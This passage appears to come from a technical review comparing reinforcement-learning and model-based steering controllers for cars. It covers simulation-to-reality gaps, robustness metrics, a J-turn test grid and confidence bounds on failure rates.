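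Vu and colleagues also trained policies on the consequences of their commands. They fixed the policy's command as the first step of the MPC's plan, let the MPC optimize the remaining steps, and penalized the rise in predicted cost. Combining this penalty with imitation and a stability condition gave an error of 4.3 cm, or 3.9 cm with DAgger. The policy that tracked best did so even though its commands differed from the MPC's by 2.3° on average, compared with 1.8° for plain imitation with DAgger.

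DAgger reduced the lateral error for all three training objectives, as expected if errors compound. All the learned policies satisfied a stability condition on a linear model of the car, so compounding increased the error without causing a loss of control. The differences are at most 1.8 cm, there is only one value per controller, and neither the track nor the car changed.

### Training on the states a policy causes

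RL is less prone to compounding error because it trains on states that result from the policy's own commands. When an early version of the policy lets the car drift off the path, the off-path states become training data, and commands that bring the car back earn more reward.

*DriveMLP* (Canevaro, Schmidt et al., 2026) compared imitation learning and reinforcement learning (RL) using the same network. The comparison used nuPlan, a benchmark that scores each drive out of 100 and is built from more than 1,500 hours of recorded human driving. One version imitated the human drivers. The RL version, also called DriveMLP, drove in a simulator that replayed the surrounding traffic, and its reward depended on how closely it matched the human's recorded position and speed.

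When the test replayed recorded traffic, as in training, imitation scored 54 and RL scored 90. When the other cars instead reacted to the tested car, imitation scored 32 and RL scored 87. With reacting traffic, RL led by 53 to 55 points at every network size tested, from 112,000 to 8.7 million parameters, so a larger network did not make up for the training method.

Canevaro and colleagues added random errors to the steering and acceleration commands and compared DriveMLP with Diffusion Planner, a larger planner trained by imitation. Under strong noise and with reacting traffic, DriveMLP scored above 82, while Diffusion Planner fell from 83 to nearly 40, even though half of its training samples included artificial displacements and recoveries. They argue that such displacements follow a fixed pattern, whereas training with reinforcement learning keeps exposing the current policy's weaknesses.

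The noise test is less controlled than the comparison with a single network, because the two planners also differ in architecture and output. DriveMLP also had an advantage in this test, because RL training explores by picking commands partly at random. Canevaro and colleagues acknowledge that noisy commands do not represent distribution shift in general.

Their experiments also point to a related weakness of imitation called causal confusion, in which a policy relies on cues that accompany the right command but aren't the reason for it. A driver who is braking usually keeps braking, so a policy can match most recorded commands by continuing whatever the car is doing. It may then fail to start braking for an obstacle. Adding the car's speed, acceleration, steering angle and turning rate to the input raised DriveMLP's score from 79 to 90 but lowered the score of a transformer trained by imitation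 from 61 to 55.

### Different dynamics

RL trains a policy on states produced by the training plant. The same commands lead to different states on another plant, so the best policy for one plant can be a bad one for the other. For example, a policy that maximizes progress on dry asphalt would learn to take bends too fast for a slippery road.

The simulation lemma, a standard result in RL, bounds the effect for a fixed policy on two plants, such as a simulator and a real car. Each reward lies between 0 and 1. The largest difference in expected reward is ε_R. The largest difference between the next-state probabilities, summed over all next states, is ε_T, so the simulator puts at most a share ε_T/2 of the probability in the wrong place. In the form that Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, give,

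|V − V̂| ≤ ε_R/(1 − γ) + γε_T/(2(1 − γ)²)

where V and V̂ are the policy's expected returns on the two plants and γ is the discount factor. The quantity 1/(1 − γ), called the effective horizon, is roughly the number of steps that count. The effect of an error in the dynamics grows with the square of this horizon. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that errors in the reward are less serious, because their effect grows only in proportion to it.

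For γ = 0.99, the highest possible return is 100. If the rewards are right and the simulator misplaces 1% of the probability, the bound is 99, which rules out almost nothing. If it misplaces 5%, the bound is 495, about five times the highest possible return.

The bound is this loose because its proof counts a fresh 1% of misplaced probability at every step, and after 100 steps the total exceeds everything there was to misplace. Lobel and Parr instead track the probability that is still in the right place, which is at least (1 − ε_T/2)ᵗ after t steps. This gives

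|V − V̂| ≤ 1/(1 − γ) − (1 − ε_R)/(1 − γ(1 − ε_T/2))

For misplaced shares of 1% and 5%, the new bounds are 50 and 83. No smaller bound holds in general, because some pairs of plants reach it exactly. In a driving example of such a pair, the car stays on the road forever with one plant, but with the other it has an ε_T/2 chance of leaving the road permanently at each step.

RL chooses the policy that performs best in the simulator. On the real plant, that policy can perform worse than the best one by up to twice the bound on the simulator's error, because the simulator may overestimate the chosen policy's performance and underestimate the best policy's.

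A shorter horizon makes the bound much smaller. Canevaro and colleagues trained with a discount factor of γ = 0.7, for which misplacing 1% of the probability changes the return by at most 2.3% of its maximum. But a policy trained this way gives little weight to anything more than a few steps ahead.

Even the exact bound is of little use for an ordinary car model. If the real car always ends up 1 mm from where a deterministic simulator predicts, the two next states never coincide. Then ε_T takes its maximum value of 2, and for γ = 0.99 the bound is 99 out of 100. The lemma does not account for how far apart two states are or whether feedback brings them back together. In the wheelbase example of the previous section, a 10% error in the model made a difference of only 12 cm. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes that progress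 requires changing how designers train learned simulators, because further analysis cannot tighten the bound.

In *What Matters for Simulation to Online Reinforcement Learning on Real Robots* (2026), researchers trained a policy in simulation to drive a car to a goal position. The simulator modeled drifting inaccurately, and the real car overshot the goal. After 20 more training trials on the real car, the policy reached the goal faster and more precisely. The inaccurate modeling probably caused the overshoot, but the test does not show whether the policy had also learned to exploit the simulator's errors.

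### Exploiting the simulator's errors

Training in simulation selects policies with a high simulated return. That return can be high because the policy is good or because the simulator overestimates it, so training favors overestimated policies as well as good ones. Suppose two policies each have a true return of 10, and the simulator's estimate of each is equally likely to be 9 or 11. Each estimate is right on average, but the higher one has an average of 10.5. With ten such policies, the highest estimate averages almost 11.

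Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, call this the simulation optimization bias and define it as

E[max Ĵₙ(θ)] − max E[J(θ)]

Here θ denotes the policy's parameters, J is the policy's return in a simulator with randomly drawn properties, such as mass and friction, and Ĵₙ is the average return over n such simulators. Muratore and colleagues prove that the bias is never negative and does not grow as n increases. The proof assumes that the real plant comes from the same distribution as the simulators. If every simulator leaves out tire slip, averaging over more of them does not help. They tested their method on a ball-balancing plate and a cart with a pendulum, not on vehicles.

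*Bridging the Sim-to-Real Gap under Real-Time Constraints in Autonomous Racing* (2026) argues, without testing the claim, that simplified tire models and constant friction can make simulated cars unrealistically stable, and that policies may exploit this stability.

If the explanation is right, a simulator that predicts recorded driving more accurately will not always produce a better policy. Its accuracy is measured only on the recorded states, and training can lead the policy into others. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* gives a version of the simulation lemma with separate terms for the model's error on its data and for how far the policy departs from the one that collected the data.

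### The Sim2Sim2Sim experiment

*Dynamics Distillation for Efficient and Transferable Control Learning* (Gu, Chitta and colleagues, 2026) compares policies trained on models of different accuracy. The procedure, called Sim2Sim2Sim, goes from a detailed simulator to a fast one and back.

The detailed simulator was BeamNG.tech, which models the vehicle as a deformable body. A human drove in it for four hours on asphalt and four hours on routes that alternated between asphalt and ice. The researchers fitted several models to these data. One was a bicycle model with learned throttle and steering responses. Another was the physics-based Deep Dynamics Model from the racing tests in the previous section, with its coefficients kept within plausible ranges. A third, a transformer network, predicted the motion directly from the last 1.2 seconds of driving, without any vehicle equations.

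Each model then replaced the vehicle dynamics in GPUDrive, a fast traffic simulator, where PPO trained policies to follow trajectories that Waymo recorded on real roads. This setup ran about 6,000 steps per second, compared with two steps per second in BeamNG. After training, the policies drove a 2.8 km race track in BeamNG without further training.

The table gives results for asphalt. Prediction error is the distance between the predicted and actual positions after one second. Steering roughness is the average change between successive steering commands, on a scale where full left is −1 and full right is 1.

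| Model used in training | Prediction error (m) | Lateral error in BeamNG (m) | Steering roughness in BeamNG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycle | 0.54 | 0.09 | 0.018 |
| Deep Dynamics | 0.33 | 0.09 | 0.007 |
| Transformer | 0.21 | 0.09 | 0.034 |

The transformer made the most accurate predictions, but its policy steered almost five times as roughly as the Deep Dynamics policy and had about twice the heading error. All three policies finished the lap with the same lateral error. The transformer's policy had shown signs of problems earlier in GPUDrive, where it had the smallest lateral error but the most collisions and the most departures from the road.

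Gu and colleagues suggest that the policy may have exploited small artifacts in the transformer's predictions, but they did not test this separately. Alternatively, the transformer may have been inaccurate in states that the human driver rarely reached, so that the policy learned unnecessary corrections. Either way, the result agrees with the finding of Jank and colleagues in the previous section that ranking steering models by their errors on recorded data can put them in the wrong order.

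### Lack of exposure during training

In a second test, Gu and colleagues put seven patches of ice on the track and measured how far each policy drove before it lost control. They made both models depend on the surface, using a learned correction in the Deep Dynamics Model. With each model, they trained one policy on asphalt only and another on a mixture of asphalt and ice.

Realistic equations did not make up for a lack of training on ice. With the corrected Deep Dynamics Model, the policy trained on asphalt covered 40% of the track on average, while the one trained on both asphalt and ice covered 83%. With the transformer, the policies covered 19% and 59%. The original Deep Dynamics Model had produced the smoothest steering on asphalt, but its asphalt-trained policy covered only 30%.

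These differences are large, but each figure is an average over ten drives that varied widely. An earlier test in GPUDrive, in which the road became icy three seconds into each turning scene, gave different results. Training on ice raised the success rate from 27.5% to 39% with the transformer, but only from 18% to 19.5% with the corrected Deep Dynamics Model. That was the smallest gain in the GPUDrive test, yet the same model produced the policy that drove furthest on ice in BeamNG. All the tests took place in simulation, and the ice test included no model-based controller.

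Training on a narrow range of conditions can make a controller perform worse even when it is tested only within that range. *What Matters for Simulation to Online Reinforcement Learning on Real Robots* reports that a walking policy for a four-legged robot transferred well from simulation after training on a wide range of velocities. When the researchers cut one of the three commanded velocities to a third of its range, in both training and use, the policy was less stable on the real robot. The wider range probably gave the policy practice with motions it needed to recover its balance.

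*Race to Recovery* applies the same idea to cars. Its policy first learns to race in simulation, where it learns to start, hold and end a drift because drifting is fast. It then learns to recover a car that is out of control.

### Hidden friction

A policy's observations usually do not include friction. On a straight road at constant speed, wet and dry surfaces can give the same readings, so a policy without memory sends the same command on both.

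The bend of 20 m radius from the previous section has a top speed of 13.3 m/s when dry and 7.7 m/s when slippery. A policy that cannot tell the two conditions apart has to choose one speed for both. Suppose the reward for the bend equals the speed in m/s, with a penalty of 100 for leaving the road. The lower speed then has the higher expected return only if more than about 5% of the training roads are slippery. Below that share, the best policy takes every bend at 13.3 m/s and leaves the road whenever it is slippery, even though its training included slippery roads.

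A policy with memory could estimate friction from how the car responded to recent commands, but only if the car had braked or cornered hard enough for its response to be informative. *Temporal Attention for Adaptive Control of Euler-Lagrange Systems with Unobservable Memory* (2026) takes this approach for robot arms with friction by giving the policy a window of recent motion. *Data-Driven Predictive Control for Autonomous Vehicle Racing under Varying Friction* (2026) describes earlier work by Spielberg and colleagues, who trained a network on dry and snowy roads to predict a car's motion from its recent history. *Physics-informed Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Reach-Avoid Analysis* (2026) instead gives a drifting policy the friction coefficient directly, but the coefficient is hard to measure on a real road.

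The evidence from driving does not support a strong version of this explanation. Gu and colleagues' policies had no memory, but those trained on ice still handled much of the icy track. Telling the policies whether they were on ice reduced the distance they covered, from 83% to 29% with the corrected Deep Dynamics Model and from 59% to 54% with the transformer. Gu and colleagues think the label led the policies to rely on each model's imperfect version of ice. Without the label, the policies had to respond to sideways velocity and turning rate, which show directly that a car is sliding.

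Removing those two measurements, so that the policies observed only the car's speed, raised the lateral error on asphalt from 0.09 m to 0.26 m with the bicycle model and to 0.50 m with the transformer, but only to 0.10 m with the Deep Dynamics Model. Policies can therefore track the path much less accurately when they lack information about the car's current motion. Missing information about friction may matter more when the policy has to choose a speed before a bend, but this experiment hardly tested that because the planned trajectory already included a speed.

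*SceneFactory* (2026) compared a policy that observed the weather with one that did not, in 64 traffic scenes absent from the training data. On a moderately wet road, both reached their goals in about 78% of cases, but the policy that observed the weather got into less dangerous situations. The deceleration it needed to avoid a crash peaked at 28 m/s² on average, compared with 59 m/s² for the other policy. However, only the policy that observed the weather had trained on wet roads, so its advantage may come from that training. The wet road also had a friction coefficient of 0.86, which is much higher than that of ice.

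### Extrapolation by the network

Training determines a network's output near the training data. Farther away, the output depends on the form of the network and on weights fitted to other inputs. Vu and colleagues used tanh units, which level off for large inputs, so their policy's command approaches a constant value far from the path. With piecewise linear units, another common choice, the command eventually becomes linear in any fixed direction, and no data determine its slope. The state feedback law is also linear outside the conditions in which engineers tested it, but the designer knows the slope and can check the law's stability.

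If this explanation is right, errors should grow with distance from the training data even when the plant stays the same. Vu and colleagues state that there is little reason to expect a policy to be accurate in states absent from its data. DAgger's benefit in their experiment is consistent with this, but compounding error would also explain it, and none of the experiments above separates the two explanations. A direct test would place the car in increasingly unusual states on the training plant and compare each command with that of a controller known to recover from them.

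### Rewards without safety margins

A policy can also learn to maximize its reward and still leave no unused grip. In the study by Gu and colleagues, the reward at each step is progress along the planned path, minus penalties for abrupt commands and for errors in position, heading and speed. Crashing or leaving the road also brings a penalty, but the reward does not include a term for unused grip.

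On the bend of 20 m radius, a car at 13 m/s needs a friction coefficient (μ) of at least 0.86. In a simulator where μ is always 0.9, the car stays on the road and avoids the penalty, so slowing down to leave more grip would only reduce its progress. If μ then drops to 0.8, the car runs wide. This follows from the physics, but Gu and colleagues did not vary the reward, so their results do not show how much it contributed to the failures on ice. The reference on their race track was the fastest recorded lap, which left the policies little spare grip regardless of the reward.

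*Physics-informed Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Reach-Avoid Analysis* includes more warning signs in its objective. The policy has to reach a drift while avoiding excessive sideslip, excessive turning rate, loss of forward speed, steering at its limit and departure from the road. A designer can also build the margin into the reference speed, as Sabaa and Emam did by capping sideways acceleration. A policy that follows such a reference closely keeps most of the margin, even though its reward does not include friction.

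## How loss of performance outside training is measured

Checking these explanations requires measuring how much worse a controller drives when conditions change. The result depends on the test conditions, the scoring method and how carefully the controllers were tuned beforehand.

### The steps of a test

The tester first chooses what to vary, such as road friction. If a policy was trained in a simulator with friction coefficients between 0.6 and 0.9, the tester might pick levels outside that range, such as 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3. The tester runs the policy in closed loop at each level, because ranking steering models by their errors on recorded data can give the wrong order, as Jank and colleagues found. The tester then scores the runs and compares them with runs in the nominal condition, the one the designers prepared the controller for.

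*Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) distinguishes interpolation, where the test parameters resemble those seen in training, from extrapolation, where they differ. If a controller was trained at friction values close to 0.75 but not close to 0.4, a test at 0.75 measures interpolation and a test at 0.4 measures extrapolation. When several parameters vary, a test can also combine values that each appeared in training but never together. For example, a policy trained with an empty car on wet roads and a loaded car on dry roads has never driven a loaded car on a wet road.

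Testing a change at several strengths reveals more than testing it at one. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERO-MOR*, applied 22 kinds of change to simulated robot arms, each at three strengths. When the camera images had motion blur, one policy, OpenVLA-OFT, kept 60.5% of its normal success rate under mild blur, 28.6% under medium blur and 2.2% under strong blur. A test at a single strength could therefore have made it look either fairly robust or useless. Another policy, TBD-VLA, kept about 68% of its normal success rate at all three strengths.

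Chen and colleagues also paired every changed run with an unchanged run that had the same task and random seed, the number that fixes a simulation's random elements. Without this pairing, a controller could appear robust only because its changed runs began from easy starting positions.

### Scoring a run

The most common score for path following is the lateral RMSE,

RMSE = √((d₁² + d₂² + … + d_N²) / N)

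where d₁ to d_N are the lateral errors at the N time steps of a run. Squaring gives large errors more weight, but a long run can still hide a short excursion. A car that stays 0.1 m from its path for 99 seconds and 2 m from it for one second has an RMSE of 0.22 m. A car that is always 0.22 m off has the same RMSE, but never comes near the next lane.

The length of the run also affects the measured error if the vehicle starts away from its path. Kunapuli, Welde and colleagues (2025), in *Leveling the Playing Field*, simulated quadrotor drones that started away from a moving target and had to follow it. An RL policy had a position RMSE of 0.119 m, compared with 0.158 m for a geometric controller derived from the drone's equations of motion. The policy reduced the initial error faster but then kept a small constant error, while the geometric controller's error shrank to zero. In a long enough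 run, the geometric controller would have had the lower RMSE.

The failure rate is the share of runs that end in failure, so it depends on how failure is defined. Sabaa and Emam stop a run and record a failure when the car is 4.9 m from its path. That is more than the width of an ordinary lane, so a car could drive in the next lane without failing. Because the run stops at failure, its RMSE covers only the time before it. A controller that steers accurately for three seconds and then leaves the road can have a low RMSE, so testers need to report failures separately.

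Time off track is the share of a run that the car spends outside its lane or corridor. Unlike the failure rate, it distinguishes brief departures from permanent ones, provided that the simulation continues after the car leaves.

### Absolute and relative degradation

Let m₀ be a controller's score in the nominal condition and m₁ its score in the changed one. Absolute degradation is the difference m₁ − m₀, and relative degradation is the ratio m₁/m₀. The two can rank controllers in opposite orders. Suppose controller A's lateral error rises from 0.10 to 0.20 m and controller B's from 0.40 to 0.60 m. A has the smaller absolute degradation (0.10 m versus 0.20 m) but the larger relative degradation (2 versus 1.5). A's error in the changed condition is still only a third of B's.

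In the robot arm results, absolute and relative losses rank two policies differently. UniVLA's success rate fell from 79.0% to 39.7%, and OpenVLA-OFT's fell from 92.5% to 48.6%. UniVLA lost fewer percentage points (39 against 44), but OpenVLA-OFT kept a larger share of its original rate (53% against 50%). OpenVLA-OFT also succeeded more often in both conditions.

Which of two controllers shows the larger relative degradation can depend on whether the tester counts successes or failures. If one controller's success rate falls from 99% to 97% and another's from 80% to 70%, the first keeps a larger share of its successes, but its failures triple while the second's grow by half. A controller that often fails under normal conditions can therefore look robust when its relative increase in failures is measured. In *RoboDriveVLM* (2025), a driving model called OpenEMMA had a relative collision score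 below 100% under corrupted sensor data because it already crashed often with clean data.

RL researchers call the drop in return from training to test conditions the generalization gap. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) notes that a policy that acts at random is likely to have a gap of zero. The decision to use a controller in a changed condition should depend on its score there, so a report of degradation should include the training and test scores as well as the gap.

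An average over several conditions depends on which ones the tester included. Ten of the 22 changes in *LIBERO-MOR* affect the cameras and only two affect the surroundings, so performance in changed surroundings has little effect on the overall average. The worst case, the lowest score in any tested condition, avoids this weighting. OpenVLA-OFT kept 53% of its success rate on average but only 0.4% when its instructions contained distracting text.

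Chance affects the worst case more than it affects the average. Suppose a controller's true success rate is 80% in each of ten conditions, and the tester makes 20 runs per condition. The lowest of the ten measured rates will then be about 66% on average.

Testers who vary several parameters together can also map where a controller fails. *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers* (Chandra Shekar, Arab and Yi, 2026) defines the failure region as the set of tested conditions in which the controller fails. Its boundary consists of the conditions in which the controller succeeds but would fail if one parameter changed by one level.

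### A J-turn in 1,152 simulated trials

In a J-turn, a car reverses at speed, spins through 180° and drives on forward without changing its direction of travel. Chandra Shekar and colleagues tested a controller called G-Maneuver for this turn. It divides the turn into five phases (reversing, steering, counter-steering, accelerating forward and braking), with fixed commands in each. Measurements determine only when each phase ends. The car starts steering at a set reverse speed and starts counter-steering after it turns through a set angle.

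In *ManeuverGPT Agentic Control for Safe Autonomous Stunt Maneuvers* (Azdam, Doma and Arab, 2025), language-model agents proposed commands, tried them in the driving simulator CARLA and revised them after written feedback, without reinforcement learning. The objective combined the final heading error, collisions and abrupt changes in acceleration. The reported success rate, which is the share of trials that ended within 10° of a half turn, was 90.11% with a sedan and 70.57% with a sports coupe. All of these trials were on dry asphalt and started from the same initial condition.

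The later test, also in CARLA, covered every combination of six parameters once.

| Parameter | Levels |
|---|---|
| Weather (friction coefficient) | clear (0.9), cloudy (0.9), fog (0.85), rain (0.6) |
| Wait before the maneuver | 0.5, 2.5, 4.5, 6.5 s |
| Reverse speed at which steering starts | 6, 10, 14, 18 m/s |
| Angle at which counter-steering starts | 75°, 90°, 105° |
| Time of day | day, night |
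| Driving time after the maneuver | 0, 5, 10 s |

In each trial, the car had to turn through 180° (±10°) while the J-turn controller was active and end steady enough for normal driving to resume. For the last half second, it could rotate at no more than 20° per second, and its direction of travel could differ from its heading by no more than 15°. The tuning objective had not included the requirement to end steady.

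The car completed the turn in 215 trials (18.7%), and in 195 of those (16.9% of all trials) it had also settled by the end. It turned less than 170° in 666 trials, including 299 in which it turned less than 30°, and more than 190° in the other 271.

The drop from 90% to 17% overstates the effect of changed roads, because two of the six parameters are the schedule's own switching thresholds. Half of the twelve threshold combinations passed no trials. No trial with a half-second wait passed either, probably because the car was still settling on its suspension after the simulator placed it on the road. The best combination, with steering from 10 m/s, passed 54 of its 96 trials. All 54 were among the 72 trials with longer waits, a pass rate of 75%. This rate is somewhat inflated because it comes from the best of twelve combinations, but it is much closer to 90% than to 17%.

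The thresholds also interact. When steering started at 10 m/s, later counter-steering helped, but when it started at 6 m/s, only the earliest worked. Varying one threshold at a time could have missed this.

The weather results are weak evidence about the effect of friction. In rain, which had the lowest friction, 22.6% of trials passed, compared with 20.1% in clear and in cloudy weather. Only 4.9% passed in fog, although friction there was almost the same as on a clear day. However, the car was already rolling at 0.49 m/s at the start of the fog trials, so the low rate could come from the fog setting or from the initial speed.

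The last two parameters in the table were checks on the setup, and neither made a noticeable difference. For example, the pass rate was 16.8% by day and 17.0% at night. The grid therefore amounts to 192 physically different conditions with six near-repeats of each.

### A looser score and a shorter search

The researchers' simulation software had a built-in score that counted a trial as a success if the final heading was within 25° of a half turn and the simulator reported no collision. The score measured the heading over the whole run, including the time after the J-turn controller had handed back control. 156 trials passed this score and 195 passed the acceptance test, but only 80 passed both. Of the 115 trials that passed only the acceptance test, 73 failed the built-in score because resetting the scene triggered collision reports.

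Steering from 18 m/s and counter-steering after 105° was the best combination under the built-in score, with a success rate of 54.2%, but it never passed the acceptance test. The car typically stopped at about 158° and coasted through the remaining angle after the controller had handed back control.

The number of trials in a full grid grows quickly as parameters are added. One more parameter with four levels would have raised it to 4,608. Chandra Shekar and colleagues therefore designed a search that focuses on the boundary of the failure region. It first tests the lowest and highest levels of every parameter in each kind of weather, which takes 128 trials. If two tested points on a line have different outcomes, the search tests a point halfway between them, and repeats this until the outcome changes between neighboring levels. It also tries points in the middle of the grid, and then tests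 every neighbor of each accepted point.

The researchers replayed this search on their existing results. It stopped after 631 trials and found 181 of the 195 accepted ones, whereas a random sample of the same size would have found about 107. The 14 it missed were in two small regions, with counter-steering after 75° and steering from 14 or 18 m/s, where every point the search tried had failed.

### Two J-turns on a real car

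The researchers also performed two J-turns with a Mini Cooper in a parking lot, reversing at about 6 m/s, a speed at which the simulation predicted the maneuver could succeed. The car turned through 179.3° and 170.7°, both within the tolerance. These runs support the simulation's predictions of success but do not test its predictions of failure.

The forces in simulation matched those on the real car poorly. Sideways acceleration peaked at 1.6 and 4.9 m/s² on the real car, while the average peak in the accepted simulated trials was 17.0 m/s². The higher speed in simulation explains some of the difference, but the largest simulated values, about 4.9 times gravity, exceed what any tire can produce on asphalt. The simulated car also leaned about a tenth as much as the real one. The researchers suspect that the simulated suspension is too stiff. This casts some doubt on the failures after a half-second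 wait, which probably involved the same suspension.

The study did not test a model-based controller, so it cannot show whether one would have performed better. Its results may also not apply to policies that compute a new steering command from each measurement, because G-Maneuver's fixed commands allow little feedback.

### Camera-based policies under controlled shifts

In *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number*, Mallak and Maalouf (2026) kept each policy fixed and changed only the surroundings. The policies convert camera images into steering and throttle commands. Mallak and Maalouf trained them without reinforcement learning, using regression to minimize the squared difference between the network's commands and the recorded ones.

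The study describes the surroundings by five factors: scene (rural or urban), season, weather (dry, rain or snow), time of day, and other road users (cars or animals). In the main training set, cars drove on dry rural roads on summer days. Each test condition differed from the training set in one, two or three factors. The tests ran in closed loop in VISTA, a simulator built from recordings of real drives, with 100 episodes per condition. An episode succeeded if the policy completed 200 steps, which take just under seven seconds.

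On average, success fell by about 31% when the scene changed from rural to urban, and by as much when day changed to night. It fell by 10% when animals replaced cars and by 7% when dry weather changed to rain. The effect of combined changes was not the sum of their separate effects. Changing both the scene and the time of day reduced success by 29%, slightly less than either change alone, while changing from spring to summer and from day to night reduced it by 81%.

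The table shows success rates by the number of changed factors. A vision transformer is a network that processes an image as a set of patches. In the last row, image features from BLIP-2, a large image-and-language model, replace the raw image.

| Policy | None (%) | One (%) | Two (%) | Three (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 100 | 40.9 | 40.7 | 39.2 |
| Vision transformer, single image | 100 | 63.3 | 56.3 | 49.4 |
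| Vision transformer, 16 images | 61.0 | 60.5 | 46.3 | 36.9 |
| Vision transformer with BLIP-2 | 100 | 89.0 | 87.6 | 89.8 |

The 16-image policy succeeded less often than the single-image policy in every column, but it looks more robust by both measures of degradation. After three changes, its success rate had fallen by 24 percentage points, compared with 51 for the single-image policy, and it kept about 60% of its original success rate, compared with 49%.

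The number of changes is only a rough guide to difficulty. With one change, the BLIP-2 policy succeeded in 98% of episodes in spring but only 61% on urban roads. With two changes, urban roads and night, it succeeded in 85%. Its average success rate rises between two changes and three, probably because the two averages cover different sets of conditions. Adding night drives to its training data raised its success rate on urban roads by day from 61% to 70% and lowered it by 1.7 points in the original condition.

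The BLIP-2 policy also needed about 2.4 seconds to compute each command, which is far too slow for a moving car. Most of these changes affect what a camera sees, so the study measures perception and steering together. Nightfall would not affect a path-following controller that gets its position from a satellite receiver, but the study did not include such a controller.

### What a run of successes can prove

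If a controller fails with probability p in each independent run, the chance of seeing no failures in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper limit at 95% confidence is the value of p for which this chance is 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a controller has no failures in n independent runs, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n for large n. Sabaa and Emam recorded no failures in 30 runs with their policy or with their NMPC, which is compatible with a true failure rate of up to 9.5% for either. With no failures in 4,000 episodes, the size of a traffic test described below, the limit would be 0.075%. For the two real J-turns, it is 78%.

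Two perfect records of 30 runs therefore do not show that two controllers are equally safe. A controller that fails in 5% of runs still has a 21% chance of completing 30 runs without a failure. The limit also depends on whether the interval is one-sided or two-sided. For 20 successes in 20 trials, the formula above gives an upper limit of 13.9% on the failure rate. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, gives a lower limit of 83.2% on the success rate, which is equivalent to an upper limit of 16.8% on the failure rate. The survey uses a two-sided interval, which replaces 0.05 in the formula with 0.025.

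Telling two success rates apart takes many trials. According to *Physical AI*, a tester needs about 356 independent trials per policy for an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 60% and 70%. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) reports that, with 20 trials per policy, an 18-point lead still leaves more than a one-in-ten chance that the lower-scoring policy is actually better.

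Graded scores can reduce the number of trials needed. The same survey cites a comparison that took 80 trials with only success or failure recorded, but 18 with a continuous score. Measuring lateral error may therefore reveal a difference between two steering controllers in far fewer trials than counting failures, although it provides less information about rare failures.

All these calculations assume that the runs are independent and represent the conditions of interest. Thirty starts on one bend support a claim about that bend, but not about other bends or wet roads. The 16.9% in the J-turn study is a share of a grid of test conditions that the researchers chose, so it does not estimate the chance of success on real roads.

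The tester's choices can also bias a result. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* describes a protocol in which testers write down the success criteria before the first run and have someone else score the runs. The testers match the starting conditions, alternate between policies without revealing which one is running, and report counts instead of percentages.

### Conditions for a fair comparison

RL training optimizes a policy for a stated objective, often on the test task itself, while engineers commonly tune a model-based controller by hand until it works well enough. Kunapuli and colleagues measured the effect of this difference on a simulated drone that had to move the end of an attached arm along smooth curves. The RL policy earned an average reward of 13.62 out of 15. The geometric controller earned 13.49 with hand-tuned gains, but 13.79 after an automatic search tuned them to maximize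 the same reward. These margins are small, and the policy kept its lead on a drone without an arm, 14.20 to 13.45.

For a fair comparison, both controllers also need the same information. When Kunapuli and colleagues removed the next ten points of the target's path from the policy's observation, its reward fell from 13.62 to 11.56. In a driving test, an MPC that plans with the curvature of the next bend has a similar advantage over a policy that observes only the curvature at its current position. It would be just as unfair to give only one of the controllers the true friction coefficient.

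Equal tuning effort is harder to define. The drone policy trained for 200 million simulated steps, while the geometric controller had eight gains to tune, so giving both the same number of trials would make little sense. A more useful rule is to tune both for the same objective until further tuning stops helping. Sabaa and Emam tried 30 random sets of weights for their NMPC, and the most accurate set reduced its lateral RMSE on the training curve from 0.474 m with the default weights to 0.309 m, compared with 0.314 m for their policy. With those weights, the NMPC used more energy than before but still less than the policy.

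The tuning conditions have to be separate from the test conditions for both controllers. If engineers adjust an MPC after seeing its results on a wet road, further tests on that road no longer measure how it performs outside its tuning conditions. The same applies to the test track when researchers choose a policy from ten training runs because it did best there.

Another drone experiment shows how strongly preparation can affect the outcome. When Kunapuli and colleagues prepared a learned policy and a geometric controller with idealized motors and tested them with realistic ones, the policy's reward was 2.9 and the geometric controller's was 12.7. When they prepared both with realistic motors, the policy scored slightly higher, with 13.1 against 12.6. Only the first comparison measures robustness to an unfamiliar motor, because in the second the designers knew the motor in advance.

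## Simulated steering tests on new paths, slopes, sensors and vehicle dynamics

Simulation lets researchers change one condition at a time and test several controllers on the same runs. Sabaa and Emam changed the path, the road's slope and the vehicle's dynamics, and compared their PPO policy with an NMPC, a state feedback controller and a Stanley controller. The NMPC was more accurate on new paths, but the policy had lower error on a slope and with tires that slip. It is less clear how much of the policy's advantage comes from learning, because different cost weights made the NMPC much more accurate on the training curve.

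### Four controllers on one plant

In the basic test, all four controllers steered the same simulated car, which followed the bicycle equations, and updated their commands every 0.1 s. The NMPC used the same equations for its predictions, so its model matched the car exactly until the researchers changed the simulated dynamics. A standard run began at 3 m/s, with the car half a meter to the left of the path and pointing 0.1 rad to the left of the path's direction. The lateral RMSE therefore includes errors during the recovery from this start as well as errors afterwards.

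The table gives lateral RMSE in meters. The rows with 30 starts and 30 paths are averages, and the others come from single runs. No controller was retrained or re-tuned for these tests except Stanley, which Sabaa and Emam re-tuned for tire slip.

| Test | PPO | NMPC | State feedback | Stanley |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training curve | 0.314 | 0.474 | 1.155 | 1.666 |
| Training curve, 30 starts | 0.387 | 0.520 | 1.337 | 1.713 |
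| Double lane change | 0.197 | 0.112 | 0.198 | 0.124 |
| Chicane | 0.189 | 0.135 | 0.451 | 0.141 |
| 30 random paths | 0.256 | 0.163 | 0.375 | 0.304 |
| Training curve with unmodeled slope | 0.311 | 0.524 | 1.031 | not reported |
| Tire slip | 0.473 | 0.560 | 0.740 | 2.008 |

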